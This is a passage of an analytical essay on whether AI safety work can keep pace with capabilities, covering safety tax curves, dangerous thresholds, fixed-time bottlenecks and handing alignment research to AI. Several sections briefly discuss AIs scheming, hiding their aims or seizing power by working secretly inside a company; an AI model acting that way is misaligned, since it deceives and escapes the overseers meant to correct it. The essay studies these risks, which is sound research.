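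Computer security work is never finished, because new software keeps giving attackers new ways in. If alignment is like that, the amount of safety work required rises for as long as capabilities do, and developers have to keep devoting resources to it. Most real problems combine lasting solutions with continuing demands on resources. Error-correcting codes still use up a little of every signal, and programmers can often fix a particular security hole for good even though others will appear.

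Boaz Barak thinks AI safety is closer to security. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that developers will need many layers of defence during training and after release. Some of these have to exist before a discovery can do any good. An AI that found every flaw in the world's software wouldn't help much if companies had no way to send out fixes. Even then, people can be slow to act. In 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has tampered with a file. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

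Barak therefore wants developers to always use a fixed share of their computing power for safety research, monitoring and damage control. He adds that the share must be "sufficiently high", which nobody can judge without some idea of the safety requirement, so his proposal involves more than the rate meaning it resembles.

### Handing the research to AI

People may not have to do all of the safety work themselves. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a smaller target, an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try more ideas in parallel. It wouldn't have to be fully aligned either, as long as it sometimes produced useful ideas and people could recognise them. Leike found it much easier to judge an alignment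 idea than to think of one.

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when it gave a new team, co-led by Leike, four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It has since disbanded the team.

How much this helps depends on when a suitable AI arrives. Suppose the danger threshold is 10 years away, but people working alone would need 12 years to finish the safety work. If after 6 years they can hand the rest to an AI that does 6 years' worth of research in one year, the work is finished after 7 years, 3 years before the threshold. If that AI arrives only after nine and a half years, it finishes the remaining work in 5 months, one month before the threshold.

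Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes what AIs would have to be like for people to hand over nearly everything to them, including strategic decisions. The AIs must not be scheming, must do good work on messy, philosophical problems where people can't check the results, and must judge when it is safe to build a more capable successor. They needn't be perfect, because AIs that are aligned and wise enough might make each generation better than the last. Redwood Research is fairly confident that this process is possible, but much less sure how hard it would be to start.

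It recommends handing over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, since more capable ones are more likely to scheme. If the first AIs are good enough, it guesses that they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks, given about a month's lead over outside dangers such as a rival's less careful project. But a rushed handover would still pose huge risks, and Redwood Research would much prefer to gain more time.

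Some critics deny that the target is any smaller. To hand over safely, people must be able to tell good research from research that merely looks good, and must make sure that each generation of AIs passes its alignment on to the next. The critics think these problems are already the core of aligning a superintelligence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies tasks that would be especially hard to check because they have no clear standard of success and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. One is choosing which lines of research to pursue. Another is measuring alignment itself, since researchers have to use stand-ins such as honesty.

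Carlsmith doubts that almost all of the difficulty lies in automating research at the level of top human experts, and he expects superintelligence to bring further problems. If he is right, automating that research is easier than solving the whole problem, though people could still fail to do it.

Barak objects to the plan's timing, which assumes a period when AI can do expert safety research but companies haven't yet deployed powerful AI in dangerous settings. He doesn't expect such a period, because AI improves unevenly and many companies in many countries are releasing it as it improves. An automated researcher would also need to browse the web and use other people's data and software, all of which give attackers a way in, so some of the security work has to be done before automated research begins.

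This is a good objection to waiting for AI to do the work, and events so far fit it. Anthropic was already selling its models widely when Claude led only about a quarter of its AI R&D. But the objection doesn't show that handing the work over to AI would be useless. Some dangers may arise only at capability levels well beyond those of the first good automated researchers, and developers could keep some systems out of dangerous settings in the meantime.

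Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, supports handing the hard parts of alignment to AI but thinks people should still work on them now. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he expects automation to be gradual, so people may still have to do much of the work when the hard problems arrive. Aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of them. People who haven't worked on these problems won't know what to ask of the AI or how to judge its answers. In a race, the AI may also not have time to do everything at the end. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* similarly considered getting good alignment research out of early AI systems about as important as having people do the research themselves.

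### How big is the problem?

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a widely shared diagram of how hard alignment might be. The scale runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and P versus NP, to impossible. P versus NP is the open mathematical question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Informed people's estimates fall all along this scale.

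Hubinger thinks alignment would be no harder than the steam engine if developers only had to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. But he doesn't think we have seen much evidence against Apollo-level difficulty. He considers most current models pretty well aligned, but people can still check what they do. The harder test will come with systems whose work is too complex for people to judge, or that developers have trained to pursue goals over long periods, such as running a business. Training on long-term goals could reward a system for seeking power and hiding its real aims. In early 2024 he gave this kind of training a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and he still considers it the most worrying route to misalignment. So people could align today's models well without learning much about how much work remains.

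It isn't even clear what "as hard as the steam engine" means. It could refer to all the effort of building steam engines or only the effort of making them safe. One alignment researcher chose the second reading and tried to express the scale in person-years, relying heavily on chatbots for the estimates:

| | Estimated effort, in person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
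| Rocketry, up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million |
| AI safety, 2001 to early 2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

The last range is wide partly because the chatbots' estimates differed. One chatbot's upper estimate of the AI safety work people had done was about 12,600 person-years, while another's lower estimate was 12,000.

The same researcher guesses that the field is 10–20% of the way to aligning superintelligence. If the rest of the work goes at the same rate, the total is anywhere from 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. The top of his range is fifteen times the bottom, but still less than a tenth of Apollo's total. He also calculates that if the field keeps growing by about 20% a year, in five years it will have done two and a half times as much work as it has so far, and would be 25–50% finished. Growth of 50% a year would get it to 40–80%.

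These numbers are too rough to plan around, but they show how a field can grow quickly and still finish its work too late. They also rest on the assumption that every person-year is equally valuable. If alignment resembles P versus NP and needs a new idea, hiring ten times as many people may not bring a solution ten times closer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has used his own person-year model to argue that the order of the work also matters.

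A problem that is easy on Olah's scale could also go badly. Steam boilers killed many people while engineers spent most of two centuries learning to make them safe. AI developers can't learn from failures in the same way if the first serious one is a global catastrophe.

### Safety tax functions

So far, "enough" has meant a fixed amount of work. Owen Cotton-Barratt asks how that amount changes as a technology becomes more powerful. He begins by graphing the level of safety required as a function of capability, R(C). The curve rises and then flattens if the problem can be finished, but keeps rising for a problem like computer security.

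We can measure both axes in the same units by estimating how many dollars or months of researchers' time each level would take. The safety tax is the safety investment that a given level of capability requires, divided by the capability investment needed to reach that level. If reaching some level of capability costs $100 billion and making it safe costs $5 billion, the tax is 5%.

Because investment may grow by many orders of magnitude, Cotton-Barratt puts both axes on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount by ten. All the points with a 10% tax lie on one diagonal line, and those with a 100% tax lie on another line parallel to it. In the final version, he puts the tax itself on the vertical axis, so a constant tax is a horizontal line and the curve directly shows the size of the tax at each level of capability.

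Safety is a matter of degree, so a full graph has many curves, like the contour lines on a map, each showing the tax required to keep the risk at a certain level. The contour for a 1% chance of catastrophe lies above the contour for a 10% chance, because lower risk requires a higher tax. If people expect developers to accept a tax of 20%, they can draw a horizontal line at 20% and see which contours it crosses. For a well-understood technology, the contours are usually close together, and a slightly higher tax removes most of the risk. For AI they may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

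Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be low at first, when systems are too weak to do much damage. It should eventually settle at a steady level, when people have discovered all the important safety methods and only have to apply them. In between, they also have to do the research, so the tax usually peaks then.

The height of the peak probably matters most. Developers could easily agree to a tax of 0.1%, but spending a thousand times as much on safety as on capabilities would take extraordinary cooperation. A sudden peak is harder to handle than a gradual one because nearly all new work may have to go into safety for a while. The length of the peak matters too, since companies and governments may accept a brief sacrifice more readily than a lasting one.

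For AI, Cotton-Barratt places the peak at mild to moderate superintelligence. A system about as smart as a person would struggle to take over the world. It would need an independent base of power, or would have to work secretly inside a far more powerful company that was watching for this. Strong superintelligence would be much more dangerous, but he thinks that by then moderately superintelligent systems will have worked out most of the theory of aligning minds like theirs. Developers may also have learned to build systems that think safely without much supervision.

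The systems in the middle are powerful enough to be a serious danger, and people don't yet have that theory. This is also when AI is most likely to have automated some kinds of research far better than others. Capability research may be automated first, because safety research is harder to measure and may need a kind of philosophical judgement that AI systems are slow to acquire. If so, developers would have to spend more on safety to make the same progress, which would raise the tax.

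He isn't very confident about any of this, and admits that uneven automation could favour safety instead. One reader thought a superintelligence that does what its developers intend would have only a 30–40% chance of being philosophically competent unless they worked hard to make it so. If that reader is right, the tax may not fall as soon as Cotton-Barratt expects.

Redwood Research describes a similar tax for AIs that have taken over the research. It thinks the extra work needed to keep successors trustworthy could be negligible or ten times the work of making them more capable. Since it wants to hand over the research when AIs are about as capable as top human experts, the AIs, rather than humans, would have to deal with Cotton-Barratt's peak.

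### A steady 20%

Suppose the tax is 5% early on, 40% in the middle and 10% at the end, and a developer always invests 20% as much in safety as in capabilities. Amounts in the table are running totals in billions of dollars.

| Stage | Invested in capabilities | Tax | Safety investment required | Safety investment at 20% | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 5% | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| Middle | 200 | 40% | 80 | 40 | No |
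| Late | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 200 | Yes |

The developer would have gone through the middle stage with only half the safety work that stage required. An auditor who looked only at the last row would miss this and find that the developer had done twice as much safety work as it needed to.

The developer could have passed at every stage for half the money. After the early stage, it has invested $20 billion in safety. If it invests another $60 billion during the next $100 billion of capability work, it reaches the $80 billion it needs by that point. It then needs $20 billion more during the final $800 billion of capability work, which is 2.5% of that amount.

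The same example shows why a sudden peak is harder to meet. Suppose the tax stays at 5% until capability investment reaches $190 billion, then jumps to 40% at $200 billion. At $190 billion, the developer has invested $38 billion in safety. It must invest another $42 billion in safety while spending only $10 billion more on capabilities. To its capability researchers, this would feel much like a pause.

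Money is a convenient unit, but it is a poor guide to when safety work can be done. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that some of this work may be impossible to start until systems reach a certain capability, and that some may need time for people to think. A developer therefore can't always buy the missing work when the peak arrives.

### One condition for all three meanings

A developer that wants to stay within a tolerable risk needs S ≥ R(C) whenever it builds or runs a system. The three meanings of keeping pace are what this condition amounts to when the requirement has a particular shape:

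- If R(C) = kC, where k is a constant, the requirement rises in proportion to capability. A fixed ratio of safety to capability is then enough, provided it is at least k. If we choose units that make k equal to 1, a developer that starts with enough safety only has to make sure that safety advances as fast as capability.
- If R(C) = C − g, where g is a constant, developers can tolerate a gap of up to g. A developer whose gap is no bigger than that today stays safe as long as the gap doesn't grow.
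- If R(C) is flat at some amount R\*, there is a finish line. Once S reaches R\*, people can stop safety research however far capability advances.
- If people have already done all the work required below the threshold C\*, and the requirement then jumps, they must finish the extra work before AI systems reach C\*. This is the threshold meaning, in which slack has to be zero or more.

More generally, a developer with exactly as much safety as it needs will stay safe if

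dS/dt ≥ R′(C) × dC/dt,

where R′(C) is the steepness of the requirement, or how much more safety each extra unit of capability demands. In the 5%, 40%, 10% example, the requirement rises from 5 to 80 while capability goes from 100 to 200, an average steepness of 0.75. It then rises from 80 to 100 while capability goes from 200 to 1,000, which is only 0.025. The speed that safety needs, relative to capability, falls by a factor of 30 between the two stretches.

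So people who disagree about what keeping pace means may be disagreeing about the shape of R. Those who recommend a fixed ratio are betting that R has no steep stretch, or that the ratio is high enough to cover one. The hope of "solving" alignment depends on R levelling off.

### Several thresholds, which people may notice too late

There is more than one dangerous threshold. The abilities to help someone make a biological weapon, to attack computer networks and to take control from humanity may arrive years apart, and companies' safety policies set separate thresholds for different dangers. This complicates the threshold meaning, but people can still apply the condition to each danger separately. Suppose a cyberattack threshold is 3 years away and needs 2 years of safety work, while a takeover threshold is 10 years away and needs 8. If separate teams work on them, the first has 1 year of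 slack and the second has 2. But if the same people have to do one job after the other, they finish the second in year 10, with no slack.

Nobody knows where the thresholds are or how much work they require, but people can still reason about slack in terms of probability. Suppose the safety work will take 8 years, and the threshold is equally likely to be 6, 8, 10 or 12 years away. The work is then on time in three cases out of four. Finishing it two years sooner, or delaying the threshold by two years, would make it on time in all four.

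Carlsmith takes a similar approach. He says people can't control how hard alignment is, but they can partly control how competently they respond. He thinks they should do whatever most improves the overall chance of success, rather than devote all their effort to guaranteeing safety against the hardest possible version of the problem, which may be impossible. But he finds it disturbingly plausible that the problem is extremely hard, and he is troubled by how many plans seem to amount to dying if it is.

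A plan to finish safety work before a dangerous threshold isn't much use if people recognise the threshold only after AI systems have crossed it. Barak suspects this will happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. He compares it to a recession, which economists officially declare only in retrospect. Dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed for the same reason, which is that AI systems improve continuously and are good at some things and bad at others.

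Comparing speeds or gaps wouldn't warn developers either, but they can leave a margin. If tests tend to reveal a dangerous capability six months after it appears, developers who wait for the test result before finishing the safety work will be at least six months late. Developers therefore have to plan from a forecast and assume that their systems are already more capable than the tests suggest.

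Redwood Research thinks developers should ideally hold back further capabilities until they have presented good evidence that the next system is safe, but it considers this unlikely to happen. It expects developers to have only a poor idea of how much time the AIs will need after the hand-over, so they would have to guess how much of their lead to use preparing the AIs and how much to leave for the AIs' own work.

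## Why speeding up both equally can still leave too little time

Suppose AI makes capability research and safety research both run five times as fast. Neither has gained on the other, so on the rate and gap meanings safety is still keeping pace. On the threshold meaning, safety also keeps pace if AI speeds up every part of the safety work, because work that was going to be finished before the danger arrives will still be finished first. But if some parts take a fixed amount of calendar time, the danger can arrive before the work is finished.

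### If all the work speeds up

At today's speeds, v<sub>C</sub> for capability and v<sub>S</sub> for safety, AI systems reach the threshold C\* after C\*/v<sub>C</sub> years. By then, people have made v<sub>S</sub> × C\*/v<sub>C</sub> units of safety progress. Now multiply both speeds by the same factor, a. AI systems reach the threshold after C\*/(a × v<sub>C</sub>) years, and safety progress by that date is

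a × v<sub>S</sub> × C\*/(a × v<sub>C</sub>) = v<sub>S</sub> × C\*/v<sub>C</sub>.

The a's cancel, so developers arrive at the threshold with exactly as much safety progress as before. Only the date has changed.

In the running example, the threshold is 10 years away and the safety work takes 8 years. If both go five times as fast, people finish the safety work after 1.6 years and AI systems reach the threshold after 2. The safety work still finishes first, but slack falls from 2 years to 0.4, or about five months. In general, equal acceleration divides slack by a. It also divides any delay by a, so safety work that was going to be 2 years late would be about five months late. The shorter delay wouldn't make anyone safer at the threshold, because the same amount of safety work would still be undone at that point.

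Whether the lost slack matters depends on what people would have used it for. Suppose the safety work needs another year of research at today's speed. At five times the speed, that research takes about ten weeks, which is about half of the five months of slack, just as a year is half of two years. But suppose people have to wait six months for something AI can't speed up, such as a court ruling. That wait would have fit into two years of slack, but it is longer than five months.

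### If some of it takes a fixed time

Fixed-time work is safety work that takes a set amount of calendar time however much labour or AI help people add. Suppose 1.5 of the 8 years go to a trial of the finished safety method, which can't begin until the rest of the work is done. At today's speed, the work still takes 8 years in total. At five times the speed, the other 6.5 years of work take 1.3 years, but the trial still takes 1.5. The total is 2.8 years, and AI systems reach the threshold after 2, so the safety work is almost ten months late.

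A developer who compared the speeds of the two fields would get no warning of this until the trial begins, about eight months before the threshold. For the first 1.3 years, capability and safety both advance by 5 units a year, and both reach 6.5. When the trial begins, safety slows to 1 unit a year while capability stays at 5. Over the whole 2.8 years, safety work averages only 2.9 times its speed before the speedup, so someone who holds the rate meaning can fairly say that safety did not keep pace.

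To find how much equal acceleration the example can take, we can ask when the safety work is still on time:

6.5/a + 1.5 ≤ 10/a.

Multiplying both sides by a and rearranging gives 1.5a ≤ 3.5, so a can be at most 3.5/1.5, or about 2.3. If T is the time to the threshold at today's speed, W is the safety work that AI can speed up and F is the fixed-time work, the critical factor is

(T − W)/F.

Since slack today is T − W − F, the critical factor equals 1 + slack/F. With 2 years of slack, the factor is 5 if the fixed-time work takes six months and about 1.7 if that work takes three years.

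Beyond the critical factor, the rest of the safety work has to speed up more than capability research does. If capability research goes five times as fast, the 18-month trial leaves half a year for the other 6.5 years of work, which would have to go 13 times as fast. If capability research goes seven times as fast, AI systems reach the threshold after 1.4 years. The trial alone takes longer than that, so no speed-up of the other work would be enough.

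| Speed-up of capability research | Years to the threshold | Years to finish safety work with the same speed-up | Slack, in years | Speed-up that the rest of the safety work needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 | None |
| 2 | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 3.7 | −0.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.8 | −0.8 | 13 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.6 | −0.9 | 39 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | −1 | No speed-up is enough |

Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. If a fifth of a program has to run one step at a time, extra processors can make the whole program at most five times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people who work with AI agents. The agents can share out the routine parts of a task, but they have to wait for a person to think through whatever is new. In the running example, the fixed-time work takes 1.5 of the 8 years, so the safety work as a whole can go at most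 5.3 times as fast.

The trial causes less delay if it can run alongside the other work. At fivefold speed, all the work then finishes after 1.5 years, half a year before AI systems reach the threshold. The limit on the speedup rises from 2.3 to about 6.7 (10/1.5), because at that speed the trial alone takes as long as AI systems take to reach the threshold.

Finishing the slow work before research speeds up is better still. If people spent the first 18 months on it at today's speeds, 6.5 years of safety work and 8.5 years of capability work would remain, and the safety work would finish first however much both sped up equally after that. This is a good reason to start slow work early, although some of it, such as a trial of a method that doesn't exist yet, has to wait.

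### Capability research has slow steps too

The calculation so far has assumed that AI can speed up every part of capability research, which biases it against safety. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why this assumption is unrealistic. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has the same problem. Computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten each experiment. A million AI researchers would also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work.

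Training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Suppose that one of the 10 years to the threshold consists of four such runs, each building on the last. At fivefold speed, the other 9 years of capability work take 1.8 years and the runs still take 1 year, so AI systems reach the threshold after 2.8 years, just as people finish the safety work. The critical factor has risen from 2.3 to 5. If capability research had 18 months of fixed-time work, as safety research does, people would finish the safety work first at any speed.

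The formula 1 + slack/F therefore still works if F stands for the extra fixed time that safety needs compared with capabilities. That extra time could be small, but it could also grow, because developers are looking for ways around long training runs. Chan and colleagues mention two: improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, and training more efficiently so that a given level of capability takes less time. They say it is unclear how far either can go.

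They also estimate that a would reach 10 within about a year and a half if AI fully automated AI research, no other bottleneck appeared, and research kept paying off as it has in the past. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. A developer with 2 years of slack today would still have enough time after a tenfold equal acceleration only if safety needed less than 12 weeks of extra fixed time, and one long training run takes longer than that.

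### Soares's serial years

Nate Soares thinks safety needs far more extra time than that. In *a note about differential technological development*, he argues that much of alignment is serial work, meaning that its steps must be done in order, so adding workers doesn't shorten it.

His toy model supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in chunks of five years. That would take 180 people five years. More realistically, it would take 1,800 people ten years, if only a tenth of them did the job correctly and only half the time. The remaining 100 fall into four chunks that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. These can run side by side, so the whole job takes at least 25 years.

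Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, which leaves one year of slack. If someone's research brings AGI two years closer, all four long chunks will be a year short of completion when it arrives. Soares calls this a death sentence, even if the same research also completes all 900 years of the parallel work. A team of 180 competent people could have done the parallel work in any five of the 26 years, but the long chunks needed nearly all of them. Someone who counted only units of work would miss this difference and think that finishing nine-tenths of the job was well worth losing two years.

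This is his reply to the "two units for one" argument. It seems to him that researchers who make it are using up serial time to get a little more parallel work done. In his model, their two units save no time unless they shorten the longest chain of steps, but AGI still arrives sooner. The parallel work can overlap the serial work here, so the critical factor is 26/25, or 1.04. Speeding up everything except the serial chunks by just over 4% would use up all the slack.

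Soares made up these numbers, but he does think alignment requires a lot of serial work. Thousands of people could study an AI system's behaviour at the same time, so he considers that research parallel. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is more serial. He doubts anyone could have produced Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry without years of concentrated thought. Fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, and finding better ones may take a new generation trained in the old ideas but young enough to doubt them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he doubts a crash programme could complete them in five years.

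He therefore makes an exception for some theoretical research that might advance capabilities. He thinks the alignment progress it produces is much more serial, so he would like to see more of it, as long as the researchers don't publish advances that are especially likely to bring AGI closer.

Readers of the post questioned whether the model was fair. One asked whether building AGI also has serial steps. If it does, and a researcher advances only the parallel parts of both fields, the research brings AGI no closer and does less harm than Soares suggests. Another pointed out that Soares's historical examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineering can go much faster when more people join, as it does in wartime. Someone replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that many engineers will be useful once someone has worked out what they should build.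 Researchers may also struggle to know in advance which theoretical questions are worth 25 years of work. If they have to learn this from experiments, some of the parallel work has to come first.

Another problem with the model is that it covers only human researchers. Serial work takes a fixed amount of time only if nobody can speed up the individual steps. Adding people can't shorten a 25-year chain of ideas, but an AI system that thinks ten times as fast as a person might get through it in two and a half years.

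### What AI may not be able to speed up

Nobody has measured how much safety work takes a fixed time, but Gan assumes that a great deal of it does. In his scenario, a company that devoted every chip to safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months and need at least 17.2 months to bring it within the regulator's limit. More chips or better models wouldn't shorten this, because the speed of learning depends only on the share of its chips that the company gives to safety. Developing the final model takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows 12 months of delay, so the company has 30 months in all. If AI cut the full-speed time to 5 months, the company would have only 17 months, less than the 17.2 it needs, and no policy could meet both the safety limit and the deadline. But Gan fitted these figures to the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so they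 don't show whether safety research has such a speed limit.

Conceptual work is the least certain candidate. AI systems can think quickly, but their thinking also has to be good, and someone has to recognise that it is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. The Michelson–Morley experiment cast doubt on it in 1887, but Einstein didn't publish the theory that replaced it until 1905. A fast enough thinker might have needed much less than 18 years. But physicists could keep testing their ideas against nature until they found their mistake, whereas alignment researchers may not be able to test theirs safely on the systems that matter most.

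The evidence that AI speeds up alignment research comes mostly from problems with a clear score, such as those in Anthropic's experiment. For tasks that are hard to check, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* reports minimal progress in training AI systems to do them reliably. So it is too early to say whether AI will speed up conceptual work as much as coding, or at all.

People also need time to understand what AI systems have found. In other sciences, the supply of results is already growing faster than the time people have to read them. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports estimates that researchers produced 24% to 89% more manuscripts after they began using language models, depending on their field and background. Peer review still depends on how much time reviewers are willing to give. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) discusses the views of the mathematician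 Terence Tao, who warns that producing results, checking them, understanding them and making them part of a field's shared knowledge can advance at very different rates.

Handing the checking to AI doesn't yet solve this. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 103 teams assessed whether published research was reproducible. Human-only teams scored 94%, human teams with AI assistance scored 91%, and AI-led teams scored about 37%. The human-only teams also found more coding errors. This suggests that AI can help with checking if people stay in charge, but then the speed of the whole process still depends on them. Such results can become outdated quickly as models improve.

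*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that people should stop trying to read everything. Software could check some claims, reviewers could examine a sample of the rest, and journals could publish the error rates. AI systems could write explanations for whoever needs them. This would save a lot of time when the claims are separate, as in a large collection of mathematical results. It would be less useful for deciding whether a new AI system is safe, because that depends on how the evidence fits together. Many AI-run experiments may share a hidden mistake, especially if copies of one model designed them all, and a reviewer checking them one at a time could miss it.

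Even if AI systems do all the checking, a person still has to understand the results well enough to decide what to do next, and that takes time. Letting AI systems make that decision too would remove the delay, but people would then be trusting the systems before understanding why they should.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model, and the same must often be true of a change meant to make it safer. If a safety method changes the training process, developers may need a full training run to find out whether it works at full scale. They may then need to train the model further to check that the improvement lasts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* did not test whether its gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Long training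 runs also slow capability research, so safety loses its lead only if it needs more of them. It might need more if, for instance, developers can build a stronger model in one run but need a second to fix the problems they find.

Watching systems in use is another slow way to learn. If a failure occurs once in a million tasks, ten times as many users will come across it about ten times sooner. But extra users don't help much with a failure that appears only after an AI system has held the same job for a year. Developers could simulate that year in a few days, but they would have to work out whether the system behaves the same way outside the simulation.

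Protecting the public can also take longer than creating the danger. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time. In computer security, by contrast, they think attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. The amount of fixed-time work therefore depends on the danger, and a developer may have to estimate a separate critical factor for each one.

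Audits and laws depend on institutions that move slowly. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and that normal policymaking would be too slow if AI progress accelerated sharply. Governments could avoid some of this delay by using AI in their own work and agreeing on emergency plans in advance, and auditors could avoid some by working inside a company while it builds a model. But having five times as many AI systems to draft a bill doesn't let a legislature debate it five times as fast. Legal and institutional work is probably the clearest case of fixed-time work and the easiest to start early, since lawmakers can set up an inspectorate before anyone knows exactly what it will have to inspect.

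### Google DeepMind's plan for a shortage of time

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AGI. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will automate research, starting a feedback loop like the one Carlsmith describes for capabilities. This would leave people with "very little calendar time in which to notice and react to issues".

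They did not claim this was certain. Such a loop speeds up if each improvement in AI software produces a more than proportional increase in further research progress, which means a ratio above 1. When they wrote, the best data came from computer chess, where the estimate was 0.83. Estimates for other kinds of software were mostly above 1 but too uncertain to be conclusive. Chan and colleagues have since reported central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, again with a lot of uncertainty.

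Google DeepMind's main response is to speed up safety research in the same way. Shah and colleagues expect AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking that safety requires. In the near term, they expect it to help both fields about equally, because safety and capability researchers share many tasks, such as writing code for experiments and preparing data. They find it hard to predict which field AI will help more in the long run. If capabilities benefit much more, they say, developers may need to invest more in applying AI to safety.

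They also favour safety methods that developers could apply to today's systems at short notice, because AGI might arrive by 2030. They leave aside research that could take many years, even though it might eventually make AI much safer. This is sensible for a short deadline, but it doesn't reduce the amount of slow work that safety requires. If Soares is right that alignment depends on a long chain of conceptual progress, the plan leaves out the research that most needs to start early.

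The plan also assumes that AI capabilities won't jump suddenly relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them, though they may still jump relative to calendar time. Shah and colleagues argue that such a jump would look less abrupt if people measured it against the amount of thinking, much of it by AI, that had gone into preparing for it. In the running example, this means counting units of safety work instead of years. At fivefold speed, researchers still get 10 units done before the threshold if AI can speed up all the work, but only 7.2 if the last step is an 18-month trial.

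Shah and colleagues recognise that people would have to make decisions in a short time by human standards, and they want better ways for people to check AI-made safety research quickly. They also suggest using forecasts of dangerous capabilities to decide when to start preparing defences. These forecasts could help with slow work, provided they account for AI speeding up capability research.

The plan is weakest on the risks it postpones. Google DeepMind defers some risks, including new ones that superintelligence might bring, until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them. Shah and colleagues expect to foresee these risks in time, as long as safety research accelerates in parallel. But suppose the evidence appears when capabilities are 2 units short of the threshold. At today's speed in the running example, developers would have two years to respond. At fivefold speed they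 would have less than five months, which might be enough for AI systems to invent a defence but not for people to test it properly or pass a law requiring its use.

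## The case that losing calendar time matters little, or that speed helps

Google DeepMind's plan relies on AI doing most of the thinking that safety requires, so that people can manage with less calendar time. Some people go further and argue that losing calendar time matters little, or that moving faster makes us safer. Losing calendar time does leave less room for safety work that takes a fixed amount of time, but they could still be right if little safety work is of that kind or if waiting is itself dangerous.

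### Buying research time with chips

In 2023, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, estimated how much alignment research a careful group of developers could do during a short lead over its rivals. In the scenario, the group stays a few months ahead until further progress would carry a significant risk of an AI takeover. It then stops improving capabilities and uses all its AI systems for alignment research until the rivals catch up.

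The estimate is in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. It assumes that 100 tokens produce as much alignment progress as one second of a human researcher's work, and that the model can do this work safely. The rest is arithmetic:

1. The group trains its model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips, as of early 2023. Those chips can then run enough copies of the model to produce about 20 million tokens a second.
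2. Each copy writes about 50 tokens a second. If ten copies share the work of one researcher, each has to write only 10 of the 100 tokens, so the ten together get through five seconds of research every second.
3. Chips run for 24 hours a day and people work for about 8, which triples the speed to 15 times that of a person.

The researcher concluded that each month of lead is worth 15 months of work by 15,000 people. (Ten copies write 500 tokens a second, so 20 million tokens a second should be enough for 40,000 people. The figure of 15,000 seems to count the eight-hour day in the researchers' speed but not in their number.) Even with 15,000 people, one month of lead provides 18,750 person-years of work, which is within the range of estimates for all the AI safety work people had done by early 2026. A thousand times as much computing power, used for a four-month training run, would raise the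 number of researchers to 1.5 million.

Several of these inputs are out of date or were guesses. Companies have installed far more chips since early 2023, so the estimated supply of tokens is probably too low. The writing speed was a guess, and the rule for choosing the model's size dates from 2022. The researcher more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens, and models that reason at length before answering may need many more. If a second of research took 1,000 tokens instead, the same chips could replace only a tenth as many people at the same speed. OpenAI's latest figure of 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each human workday is far smaller than these estimates, although OpenAI was also using its chips to train models and serve customers.

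Newer chip numbers wouldn't settle how much serial work the AI systems could do. At 15 times human speed, one of Soares's 25-year chains of ideas would take 20 months, so a six-month lead would cover less than a third of it, however many copies were running. The calculation also assumes that AI systems can do every step. If people have to do a tenth of the steps at their usual speed, the whole chain goes only about 6 times as fast. The researcher acknowledged this problem, warning that a shortage of human supervisors, or their slowness, could dramatically reduce the progress AI makes.

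The lead is measured in calendar time, so a developer who loses a month of it loses 15 months of serial research. Its rivals may also be using AI, and if that speeds up their capability research fivefold, they will close a six-month gap in about five weeks. That leaves time for 18 months of serial research instead of 90. The calculation is therefore a good reason to worry less about losing a month now, when people do most of the work, but more about losing one later. The researcher thought automated alignment could save an otherwise hopeless situation, but found the prospect of a short deadline very scary and thought a collective slowdown would be much safer.

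### Dangers that build up while we wait

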